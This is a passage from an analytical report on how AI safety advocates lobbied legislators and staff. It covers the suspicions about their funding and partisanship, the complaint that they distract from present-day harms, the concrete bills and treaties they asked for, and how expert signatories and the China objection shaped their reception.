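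The last part is true but generous. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. A donor that large does not need to give instructions if the people it pays for already share its concerns. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight therefore considers the arrangement a conflict of interest regardless of the donor policy. But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree with one another about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

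The clearest evidence of influence would be a bill that a fellow had shaped to suit the funder. The Washington Examiner reported one possible case. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign buyers. Many effective altruists favor restricting chip exports to China, but so do many Republicans with no ties to them. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

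A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Bordelon treated company lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious." The comment appeared under a post about *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, his later article on the industry's campaign. The spending figures support the complaint. Fifteen fellows at Horizon's usual base salary of $105,000 would cost about $1.6 million a year, while five big tech companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues, including data centers and self-driving vehicles, and the vast majority represent corporate interests.

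But unlike a company's lobbyist, a fellow stays after the meeting to help write the memo. Bordelon also scrutinized industry, reporting in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay, through a scientific society, for AI fellows in Senate offices.

### The "cult" charge

Another of Bordelon's December articles was more about culture than money. It described a clash between effective altruists and the people who already worked on technology policy in Washington. The word "cult" entered the discussion with this article, along with remarks about advocates living in group houses and about how white and male the movement is.

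The harshest of these remarks came mostly from researchers and think-tank staff. Legislative staff contributed little, so the article is mainly evidence of how one group of policy experts saw a newly arrived, better-funded group. Some of the critics presumably competed with the newcomers for jobs and attention, though they may still have been right. Anyone who cites the article to show that Capitol Hill thought AI safety advocates were a cult is attributing other people's opinion to aides.

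The demographic remarks are at least easy to check. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which 68.8% of members were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. That average age would not be unusual among legislative assistants. The survey covers the whole movement, including people who care only about malaria or farm animals, so the advocates who visit Congress may differ.

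Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was one of two legislators who commented on the advocates themselves, and his remarks were about who they were. He had been making the general point for months, telling the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in September 2023 that protecting civil rights from AI "requires that we have diversity at the table." Booker was asking who gets to choose the subject, so an advocate can't answer him with a better argument about superintelligence.

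The other legislator was Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had called himself "freaked out" by frontier AI. Lieu accepted that the advocates were sincere, which counts against the idea that they were a front for somebody else. What bothered him was how little they said about harms that already existed. (By 2024 he also wanted them to name a specific future harm before he would legislate.)

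Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, does not deny that his foundation looks strange to outsiders. In a Semafor interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he says that "being weird is a cost" and that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage." He argues that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but that most people would never vote for. This is a reasonable defense of a foundation, but it is less useful to someone lobbying congressional staff, who work for a person who needs most people's votes.

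Berger also says the foundation took up AI about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome." This resembles the tiny-chance argument that Soares considers so damaging. Berger was describing the foundation's reasoning at the time, and he now says the early bets "look quite prescient," but a critic looking for signs of fanaticism would probably quote only the first remark.

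### Which company benefits

The suspicion that advocates serve AI companies has changed direction since 2023. In Bordelon's October article, critics feared that talk of long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would constrain tech firms. This would have benefited OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. The foundation had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who also funds AI safety groups.

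By 2026 OpenAI was backing super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposed AI safety advocates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that these super PACs, also backed by Meta and tech figures allied with President Trump, call the advocates "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, so they have an obvious interest in that accusation.

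The suspicion also has some basis. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million in April 2026. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. Federal election law does not require the group to name its other donors. Anthropic has said that good governance means more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself, and its executives may well believe this. A staffer can still reasonably ask whether a group with that donor would support a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

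Some advocates share the worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help the companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Shlegeris similarly worries about how many safety people work at AI companies. Zwetsloot, who once spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, replies that some former employees are quite critical because of what they saw there.

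A group's request is better evidence of its motives than its lobbyists' employment history. ControlAI, PauseAI US and MIRI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and it is hard to see how Anthropic would profit from a law against its main project. A financial motive is more plausible when a group asks for licensing or testing rules that a rich company could afford to meet but a start-up could not.

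Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But Smith calls it a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to become one of two main channels for charitable money from Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned IPOs. Berger's denial will be harder to believe if Anthropic money replaces the Facebook money that paid for nearly everything.

### Harms that already exist

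Legislators have made the complaint about distraction more clearly than any other, and under their own names. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, raised it at a House Science Committee hearing on managing AI risk on October 18, 2023, days after Bordelon's first article. In *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Foushee, 2023), she regretted that the debate tended to become "fixated on dramatic existential risks" based on speculation. She called those risks a legitimate subject for research, but said they should not come before bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation, which she described as "existing, fact-based risks to real people in the real world."

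Committee staff usually draft opening statements, so Foushee's may be the closest the public record comes to a staff opinion on the subject. Her criticism was fairly mild: she objected to the order of priorities, and did not call anyone a zealot or mention anyone's funding. The House Science Committee was one of the places where Bordelon had found an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow, but the fellow's presence evidently did not stop a senior member of the committee from objecting.

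Outside experts gave the Senate stronger criticism. In a written statement on Schumer's Senate website, Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, argued that no real-world evidence about AI compares with what legislators knew about nuclear weapons when they acted to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Haven wrote that existential fears "should not distract Congress" from the harms Americans are suffering today. In a statement on the same site, Okezue Bell argued that effective altruism's rich adherents divert support from groups working on algorithmic injustice and can drown out underrepresented people. Schumer's office published both statements, but his staff did not necessarily agree with them.

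Booker had practical reasons to care about which AI risks took priority. The Hill's *Booker, experts highlight civil rights concerns in artificial intelligence* describes a panel he hosted in the Capitol in September 2023. It covered mortgage algorithms that more often turn down people of color, hiring tools that discriminate against women, and hospital systems that underestimate how sick Black patients are. That month he had also introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act with two other Democrats. One of his panelists was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser who asked in Politico what the claims about catastrophe were based on. An advocate who came to Booker's office to talk only about extinction would have competed with Booker's own bill for staff time.

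It is harder to establish whether one concern crowds out another. Zwetsloot pointed out that Horizon's fellows worked on auditing AI tools for equity, among other subjects, and an office can care about both concerns. Some remedies, such as independent testing, could address both. But a legislative assistant with a hundred priorities has to neglect most of them, and a hearing about rogue AI takes up a morning that could have been spent on mortgages. None of the critics identifies a civil rights bill that failed because Congress was focused on extinction risk, though such a loss would be hard to trace.

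A visitor can do more about this suspicion in a single meeting than about the other three. The advocates could have talked about bias, and Lieu noticed that they didn't. But a staffer who works on discrimination every day might recognize a token mention.

### A partisan network

Soon after Bordelon's October article appeared, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold it and called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. This partisan charge mattered less while Democrats held the White House and the Senate, but after they lost both, it gave Republican offices a reason to distrust the whole subject of AI safety.

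The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published the fullest version of these suspicions, *The $43 Billion Machine*, in late April 2026. The group wants federal law to override state AI rules, which many safety advocates defend. It claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, and that 99.8% of their $611 million in political giving went to Democrats.

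About 86% of the headline number is pledges, mostly of future charitable giving by Anthropic's founders. Of the $5.9 billion already spent, $3.9 billion is grants by Coefficient Giving, which funds much global health and animal welfare work. Political giving is about a tenth of the spending, and its donors include Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who has invested heavily in AI and is not regarded as a doomer. The partisan imbalance is still striking. By the group's count, Moskovitz alone gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, so a Republican aide who knows that has a fair reason to be wary of organizations Moskovitz funds.

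Some people within the movement have noticed the same problem. *lukeprog's quick takes* explains what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk team does and does not fund. One commenter suspected that Good Ventures would not pay for right-of-center policy work, because the post never said that it would. The survey in Forlini found that 70% of effective altruists were on the left.

Horizon's placements are evidence against the charge of partisanship. The Washington Examiner counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's early supporters also included the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who backs conservative causes. This doesn't disprove the charge, since a strategic partisan donor would also want allies in the other party. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the Bull Moose Project makes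 this argument about lobbying, claiming that the movement retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover" while its donors, staff and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

Any group that wants a hearing from a Republican Congress, including drug companies and universities, hires Republicans. One would therefore expect the advocates to do so whether they were disguising a Democratic program or simply trying to get meetings. The claim that these hires were "cover" needs other evidence, such as a policy the advocates pitched differently to each party.

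Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 its meeting in a New York church hall brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

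Some of Trump's allies suspected astroturf, a campaign that looks grassroots but serves hidden donors. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote that one can't change a movement's ideology but can change "the wrapper on a product." Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she arrived, and that it had taken none of his money. She said that left and right work too differently to share an organization, and that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. She addressed the money but not the group's origin, which nobody disputes. Still, a front usually needs a pliable leader, and Kremer had her own following and opinions long before AI became an issue.

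The people making the partisan charge have interests too. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Josh Vlasto said that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and ran for Congress, was acting as a catspaw, or tool, of effective altruism. Vlasto once advised Schumer and is one of the few people with a background in a Senate office to have attacked the movement by name, but he was speaking as the paid spokesman for the AI industry's political committees.

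Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, made a similar accusation when Transformer asked about his finances, saying that the publication's own funders, including Open Philanthropy, were on an "ideological crusade" to stop American leadership in AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* prints the statement, links to a full list of the publication's donors and notes that Leamer did not supply a list of his. Leamer is right that Transformer has a stake in the subject, which is relevant when it reports on AI safety groups.

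"Doomer" is a convenient label because it combines several suspicions. It implies that someone is a fanatic and, when the super PACs use it, that they also help Anthropic and hold America back against China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and administration officials have attacked effective altruism by name. But Forlini reports that anti-AI feeling appeared to grow after the officials' campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

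### Whether any office treated visitors differently

No published account describes a congressional office that turned away an AI safety advocate, cut a meeting short or dropped a bill because of who paid for the advocacy. The staffer who asked Leahy whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win had clearly heard something about the movement, but Leahy still got his meeting. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because an office that distrusts a group can leave its email unanswered, and the group would never learn why.

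The limited evidence suggests that AI safety advocates kept their access to government offices. Most of the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings took place after Bordelon's articles. Republican offices continued to host Horizon fellows, and the Washington Examiner reports that many fellows received full-time job offers from their host offices or from elsewhere in government. Host offices that made these offers had a year to notice any cult-like behavior.

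Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, comes closest to claiming an effect on policymakers. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something either to "lean into" or to push back against. But her example of pushing back was the Trump administration, and she named no legislator's office.

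The effect on the advocates is easier to see. Humans First gave up on a left-right alliance within a month. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A group that spends that much to reach one party must think that the party's distrust hurts its work, even if no staffer has told it so.

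## What advocates asked legislators to do

A staffer who understands an advocate's argument and trusts the advocate still needs to know what the legislator should do. An office can't act on alarm until someone turns it into something the legislator can sign, say, ask at a hearing or introduce as a bill. The Congressional Management Foundation lists casting a vote, cosponsoring a bill and announcing a position as decisions that members of Congress make on the public record, and it estimates that each member makes dozens if not hundreds of decisions a week. If an advocate doesn't ask for a specific decision, a busy aide has to work out the next step.

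Visitors of all kinds often fail to say clearly what they want legislators to do. WWF's *What to Expect When Meeting Members of Congress & Staff*, a set of slides based on the foundation's surveys, lists problems that congressional staff ran into very or somewhat frequently when they met constituents. 81% of staff frequently met people who were vague about the action they wanted, 95% met people who didn't understand the negative consequences, presumably of their own proposal, and 23% met people who were rude. The slides aren't about AI, and they are old enough to mention members of Congress sending messages on BlackBerrys, but the answers come directly from staff, which is rare on this subject.

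### "What can I do about it?"

A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation of the threat from superintelligence to ask, "what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that they could go home fully aware of the problem and still have no idea what to do. García Martínez compares this with a constituent's complaint that there are too few buses to get people to work. An MP knows what to do about that, but no single legislator can steer the development of superintelligence, so the problem can seem overwhelming and remote.

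García Martínez has since started bringing up next steps earlier in the conversation. The first step was small, a signature on ControlAI's campaign statement, and the discussion moved on to prohibiting superintelligence only later. Some parliamentarians then also questioned ministers, spoke in debates and wrote op-eds.

In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, Wasil recalls that when he described a licensing system for frontier AI to staffers in Washington, they often asked to see it as a short bill, which he didn't have. He came to believe that people take visitors more seriously when they bring a draft. He said he would bring one next time, and he later helped write one for the Center for AI Policy.

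Many of those who asked for a draft probably had no plans to introduce a bill, since only about 10% of the offices Wasil met were considering a leading role in AI legislation. A draft would still have been useful to them. Writing one requires the visitor to decide which companies the rules cover and which agency enforces them, and a staffer can send it to a colleague who missed the meeting.

Green-Lowe has tried to estimate how much attention a proposal can expect. Suppose a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, and each topic has 25 competing proposals. The time available for one proposal is then

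3,000 ÷ (6 × 20 × 25) = 1 hour a year.

Allowing for interruptions, he puts the real figure at 20 to 30 minutes. No staffer divides the year so evenly. An aide whose boss sits on the right committee may spend weeks on one bill and ignore hundreds of others. But the aide will usually ignore a proposal that still needs several days of work before anyone can use it.

In PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, organizing director Felix De Simone sets aside five minutes of a half-hour meeting for the request, such as asking the member to cosponsor a particular bill. He warns volunteers that the staffer will probably say they can't speak for their boss but will follow up. He therefore advises volunteers to email the office right after the meeting, write again two weeks later and, if it makes sense, arrange another meeting after four weeks or more.

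For volunteers with no bill to support, De Simone suggests asking the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. This is better than making no request, but an office could agree and then do nothing without the volunteer ever knowing. One LessWrong commenter passed on a friend's story about a staffer who nodded for 20 minutes, asked no questions and then said the office would take the friend's remarks into account.

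### The industry campaign of 2024

Safety advocates found a lot of goodwill in Congress in 2023 but had few bills to propose. The following year, Politico reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI rules. The chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. Participants argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that tough safety rules would let China overtake America.

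According to Politico, the campaign had already led key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by frontier AI a year earlier, was by then co-chair of the House AI Task Force. He said perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but added, "I would need something beyond that to do legislation." He wanted to know what threat or harm a law was supposed to stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, called licensing "the wrong path." He said his colleagues had become much more realistic and, while they still thought AI could do serious harm, didn't expect an army of evil robots to take over the world.

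It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the lobbyists. Obernolte spoke after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, but he also has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and may well have already held the same opinion. Lieu's remark sounds more like a request for information than a change of mind. A drafter can write a bill that requires companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens, but can't write requirements based only on a general fear of AI.

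The companies also had an easier job because they wanted Congress to leave frontier AI alone, and Congress doesn't act on most issues even without lobbying. Wasil noted in 2023 that most bills fail for mundane reasons, especially when both parties need to agree.

Congress produced two long, nonbinding reports on AI in this period. Green-Lowe writes that a few members and many staff worked very hard to get a full account of catastrophic risks into them, without success. By his account, the words "existential" and "alignment" (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) appear only in two footnotes, which dismiss existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. Green-Lowe wanted stronger reports, so he isn't a neutral reader.

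### The Center for AI Policy's bill

Green-Lowe believes the movement wasted its best opportunity. He says that Congress panicked in spring 2023 after warnings from people such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but that AI safety advocates had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to promote it. He wanted the Center for AI Policy to have both ready for the next time.

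The center published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024, the same month Obernolte rejected licensing in his interview. A year later it revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a bigger role and government a smaller one. The revised bill would require companies to let outside auditors check their most advanced systems, and would allow a small federal office to block a release if the office was not satisfied.

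Green-Lowe reports that staff showed respectful interest in mandatory audits and invited the center back to meet more senior people. Several offices also invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense bill or government funding bills, and it submitted 15. These invitations are a concrete sign of interest, but a fairly weak one, because offices collect such proposals from many groups every year. Green-Lowe doesn't mention any member agreeing to introduce the model bill itself.

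Staff often asked political questions about a proposal. One of the most common was what some other group thought of it, since most offices prefer to back bills that are likely to pass. Offices also asked pointedly which part of the public the center represented and whom it had consulted. Green-Lowe says that when the center had nobody on staff to work on this, it had no persuasive answer and lost credibility, and a technically excellent bill would not have helped.

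The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have spent $5 million on developing ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that a terrorist couldn't use AI to design a bioweapon and order the parts by mail. This is the kind of specific harm Lieu asked for, and the bill was relatively uncontroversial, but the center was the only organization listed as an endorser. Green-Lowe thinks members of Congress take this silence as a sign that experts don't consider the danger important, and that members can save their political capital for something else.

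He concluded that the movement was funding too many researchers and too few advocates. García Martínez quotes his estimate that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, a ratio he considers backwards. He argues that companies have bad incentives and that another paper about those incentives won't change them. In one post he describes the value of the movement's work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so improving Q achieves almost nothing if P is close to zero.

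By the same formula, powerful advocacy for a poor idea is worth little or does harm, and Lieu's complaint was partly about Q. Green-Lowe was also leading an advocacy group that was about to run out of money. García Martínez, another advocate, agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources but puts less weight on the ratio.

A college student who had met congressional staffers argued in a LessWrong post that good ideas and friendly staff do not get bills passed. Even when a staffer is friendly, the student wrote, the office checks with people it trusts and with the groups that support it before acting. The student said that making an idea familiar is slow work and that winning a vote is a different and much rougher process.

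The student's example is the 2025 fight over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned on children's online safety, came close to accepting a compromise from Senator Ted Cruz that cut the ban to five years and made some exceptions. Opponents collected signatures from more than a hundred children's safety groups. The legal research group LawAI then quickly analyzed Cruz's text and concluded that it would not protect children the way Blackburn believed it would. Blackburn turned against the compromise, and the Senate rejected the ban 99–1.

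In this account, LawAI's analysis helped change Senator Blackburn's mind. But it answered the question she was facing that day, and it concerned a promise she had already made to voters. The opponents also only needed to block a proposal, which is much easier than creating a new regulator, as Green-Lowe was asking Congress to do.

The center closed soon afterward for lack of funding, which Transformer's 2025 newsletter *The moratorium fight continues* mentions in one line. Donors made that decision, so the closure is little evidence of what congressional staff thought. A former employee later admitted that nobody really knows how much the center achieved, and thought its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly.

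In September 2026, Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Hill staffers feedback on the unpublished draft of a bipartisan Senate bill. Cruz said he was working on it with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, and that it would deal with catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Policy had been preparing for this sort of occasion. The bill's subject was narrow enough to meet Lieu's demand for a specific harm.

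### The China objection

Staff ask about China whenever advocates request something that would slow American companies. In the rudest recorded version, a staffer asked Connor Leahy, now head of ControlAI's work in the US, "are you the idiots who want China to win?" Leahy agreed that it would obviously be dumb for the United States to pause alone. When he said the two countries should negotiate an agreement, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, the staffer reportedly went "huh."

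That reply is good because it removes the position the staffer had come to attack. But the story is weak evidence, because it comes from the notes of a volunteer Leahy was training, and the staffer's "huh" was not a commitment to anything. PauseAI US gave the same volunteers points to support the reply: China has said publicly that it doesn't want to lose control of AI either, bitter rivals have made arms agreements before, and so few companies make advanced chips that governments could check whether a country was complying with an agreement.

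Green-Lowe had to defend a different request, since his bill would have bound American companies whether or not China acted. He first argued that the bill would increase America's lead, because much of China's progress comes from following American work. Better security at American data centers and checks on who their customers are could therefore slow China more than audits would slow the United States.

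His second argument is that skipping the tests helps America only if a rushed superintelligence turns out to share its makers' values anyway and China is so close behind that a three-week delay for testing would let it pull ahead. To use invented numbers, if a staffer gives the first a 30% chance and the second 10%, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 3%. Green-Lowe thinks it considerably more likely that China will see the danger and hold back by itself, in which case America does better by being careful too.

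The argument depends heavily on the delay being only three weeks. A halt lasting years would give China time to catch up, so the second probability would be far higher than 10%. This is why groups that want a halt have to include China in it, while a group that wants audits doesn't need China to take part. Green-Lowe's argument also covers only superintelligence. A staffer on a defense committee may be thinking of drones and cyberattacks, where falling slightly behind could matter even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Green-Lowe's point about data center security answers that worry better.

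Advocates can also strengthen the objection by bringing up the arms race themselves. The LessWrong commenter's friend found that after others had described AI to staffers in terms of weapons and races, some staffers worried less about catastrophe and became keener to outcompete China. He now avoids such language and talks about AI that nobody can control. Another staffer told him that the country needed to innovate as much as possible and that safety shouldn't get in the way. De Simone made a similar adjustment while lobbying for PauseAI US in late 2024. He describes superintelligence as a doomsday device that would end the world no matter who built it, rather than as a weapon, which a country would want to have first.

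These reports are second-hand or come from people campaigning for a pause, but there was real support for racing to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Transformer reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that developers in both countries should hold back their AI systems "until we know it's safe." Because he said this at a hearing focused on China, an advocate can repeat it to a staffer without seeming soft on China.

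### What each request costs an office

For meetings in 2026, PauseAI US told its volunteers to start by asking legislators to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to make a public statement about extinction risk. The fallback was to ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced in September 2025. Volunteers visiting members of the foreign affairs, China or commerce committees were also to ask for a hearing.

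| Request | What the office has to do | What it costs | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement on extinction risk | Approve a few sentences in the member's name | Possible ridicule, little staff time | Over 100 UK parliamentarians backed ControlAI's statement, according to García Martínez |
| Hearing | Persuade the committee's chair, then find witnesses and write questions | Committee time and a favor from the chair | The Democratic offices one volunteer visited had little influence over Republican chairs |
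| Support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Read the bill, check who opposes it and add the member's name | Staff time and the anger of some companies | The bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee for some time |
| International halt | Call publicly for negotiations | Questions about China | "Blank stares" for the Center for AI Policy, some interest for PauseAI US |

Supporting a treaty is the most ambitious request, but it takes a House member less work than cosponsoring a bill. House members neither negotiate treaties nor vote on ratifying them, so supporting one just means making another public statement. Cosponsoring a bill is a more modest step toward safety, but the member has to defend text that opponents can go through line by line. Leahy advised the volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead, because "treaty" refers specifically to an agreement that the Senate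 must approve. One participant thought this was advice for think tank experts and noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

Advocates give different accounts of how staff react to the idea of a halt. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that raising a ban or pause tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." De Simone, who had spoken to 16 offices by late 2024, found them more receptive than one might expect to warnings about loss of control, and occasionally to a pause. Green-Lowe was explaining why his group had chosen a milder request, and De Simone was promoting the pause, so each had a reason to remember the meetings that suited him. Both accounts could also be accurate, since De Simone found offices receptive to a pause only occasionally.

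When a reader asked what would make Congress take a moratorium seriously, Green-Lowe guessed that it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, making headlines most days for months. He thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were very credible evidence that Britain, the EU and China would join the moratorium.

A bill came sooner than that. Semafor reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it that month. It has not become law, and Sanders is willing to make proposals that his colleagues don't support. But staffers who hear the request now can look up the bill, which Green-Lowe's contacts could not do.

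The volunteer who visited four offices in 2026 said that staffers asked good questions. One asked how soon the danger might arrive, and another asked whether the group dealt with the AI companies. None of the four offices is reported to have promised a statement or a cosponsorship, and agreement alone might not have secured either. At a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament, one MEP said that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support.

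## What gave the case weight: experts, voters, evidence and manner

The MEP who would not act without public support already agreed with the argument. Legislators and their staff also want to know who else believes a claim, whether voters care about it, and whether they can see evidence for themselves. They form an opinion of the person making it too. The most detailed account of what seemed to work comes from ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians.

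### The 2023 statement and its signatories

García Martínez compares two ways to open a briefing. The advocate can simply claim that AI poses an extinction risk, and then has to prove it. Or the advocate can say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies declared in 2023 that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and then show the list of signatories. García Martínez explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are scientists whose research helped make modern AI possible, then points out the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians scan the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

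The second opening is easier to defend because it is a claim about who signed a document, which anyone can check. A listener who wants to dismiss the danger now has to say why so many people who know the subject are wrong, or why they would sign something they don't believe. The advocate still has to explain how AI could kill everyone, and that explanation takes as many steps as before, but the listener has a reason to hear it out. When the names surprise people, García Martínez admits having felt the same way and wondered what was driving the concern, which leads into how developers build AI.

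A staffer can also pass the list on to a boss without vouching for the argument. Warnings from politicians are useful in the same way. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic," so an MP from his party takes little risk by agreeing. Offices in Washington often ask what others think of a proposal. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US was delighted when the MIRI employee at PauseCon showed him a graphic of statements from both parties, and they printed a copy for their next meeting.

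Signatures are a reason to consider a claim but don't prove it. The 2023 statement is one sentence long, gives no probability and proposes no law, and the people who signed it disagree about what to do. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, and their companies have gone on building more powerful AI. Staff can also find experts on the other side. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Min quotes Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, telling House members at a roundtable in April 2026, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Atkinson also wanted serious federal funding for AI safety research, which was part of what advocates wanted.

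### The suspicion of hype

Some British parliamentarians responded to the list by saying that tech executives exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern but replies that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton have given the same warning, as have current and former employees of the companies. García Martínez also points out that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some of the employees were willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars. A later example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon had been there for only four months and gave up his equity.

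These replies work well against the idea that the warnings are a sales technique. They don't show that the warnings are right, since someone can sacrifice a fortune for a mistaken belief. An advocate could also avoid the objection by leaving the executives off the list, but the list would then lose much of its force, because it unsettles parliamentarians to see the names of the people who are building the technology.

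Critics have used the hype objection to suggest opposite motives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to slow down because they are spending so much money, rather than for safety. A company trying to impress investors would want AI to sound powerful, while a company short of money might want a respectable excuse to slow down. Both could issue the same warning, so a staffer can't tell the motive from the warning alone.

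By fall 2026 the executives' names had become a liability in some offices. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers were tired of hearing AI leaders alternate between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary," so opening with Amodei's signature would hurt an advocate in Moreno's office.

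Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also distrusts the executives, but he draws a conclusion that helps the advocates. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he told Curi. Advocates don't have to persuade someone with that view that the government should make those decisions instead.

### What voters want

Experts can tell a legislator that a problem is real, but not whether constituents care about it. Legislators often misjudge what their constituents think. In 1963 the political scientists Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the views of voters in House districts with what their representatives believed those views were. On civil rights, which was widely debated, the correlation was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On foreign affairs it was only 0.19. Until recently, catastrophic risk from AI was much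 more like foreign affairs than civil rights, so an office could learn something new from a poll or a letter about it.

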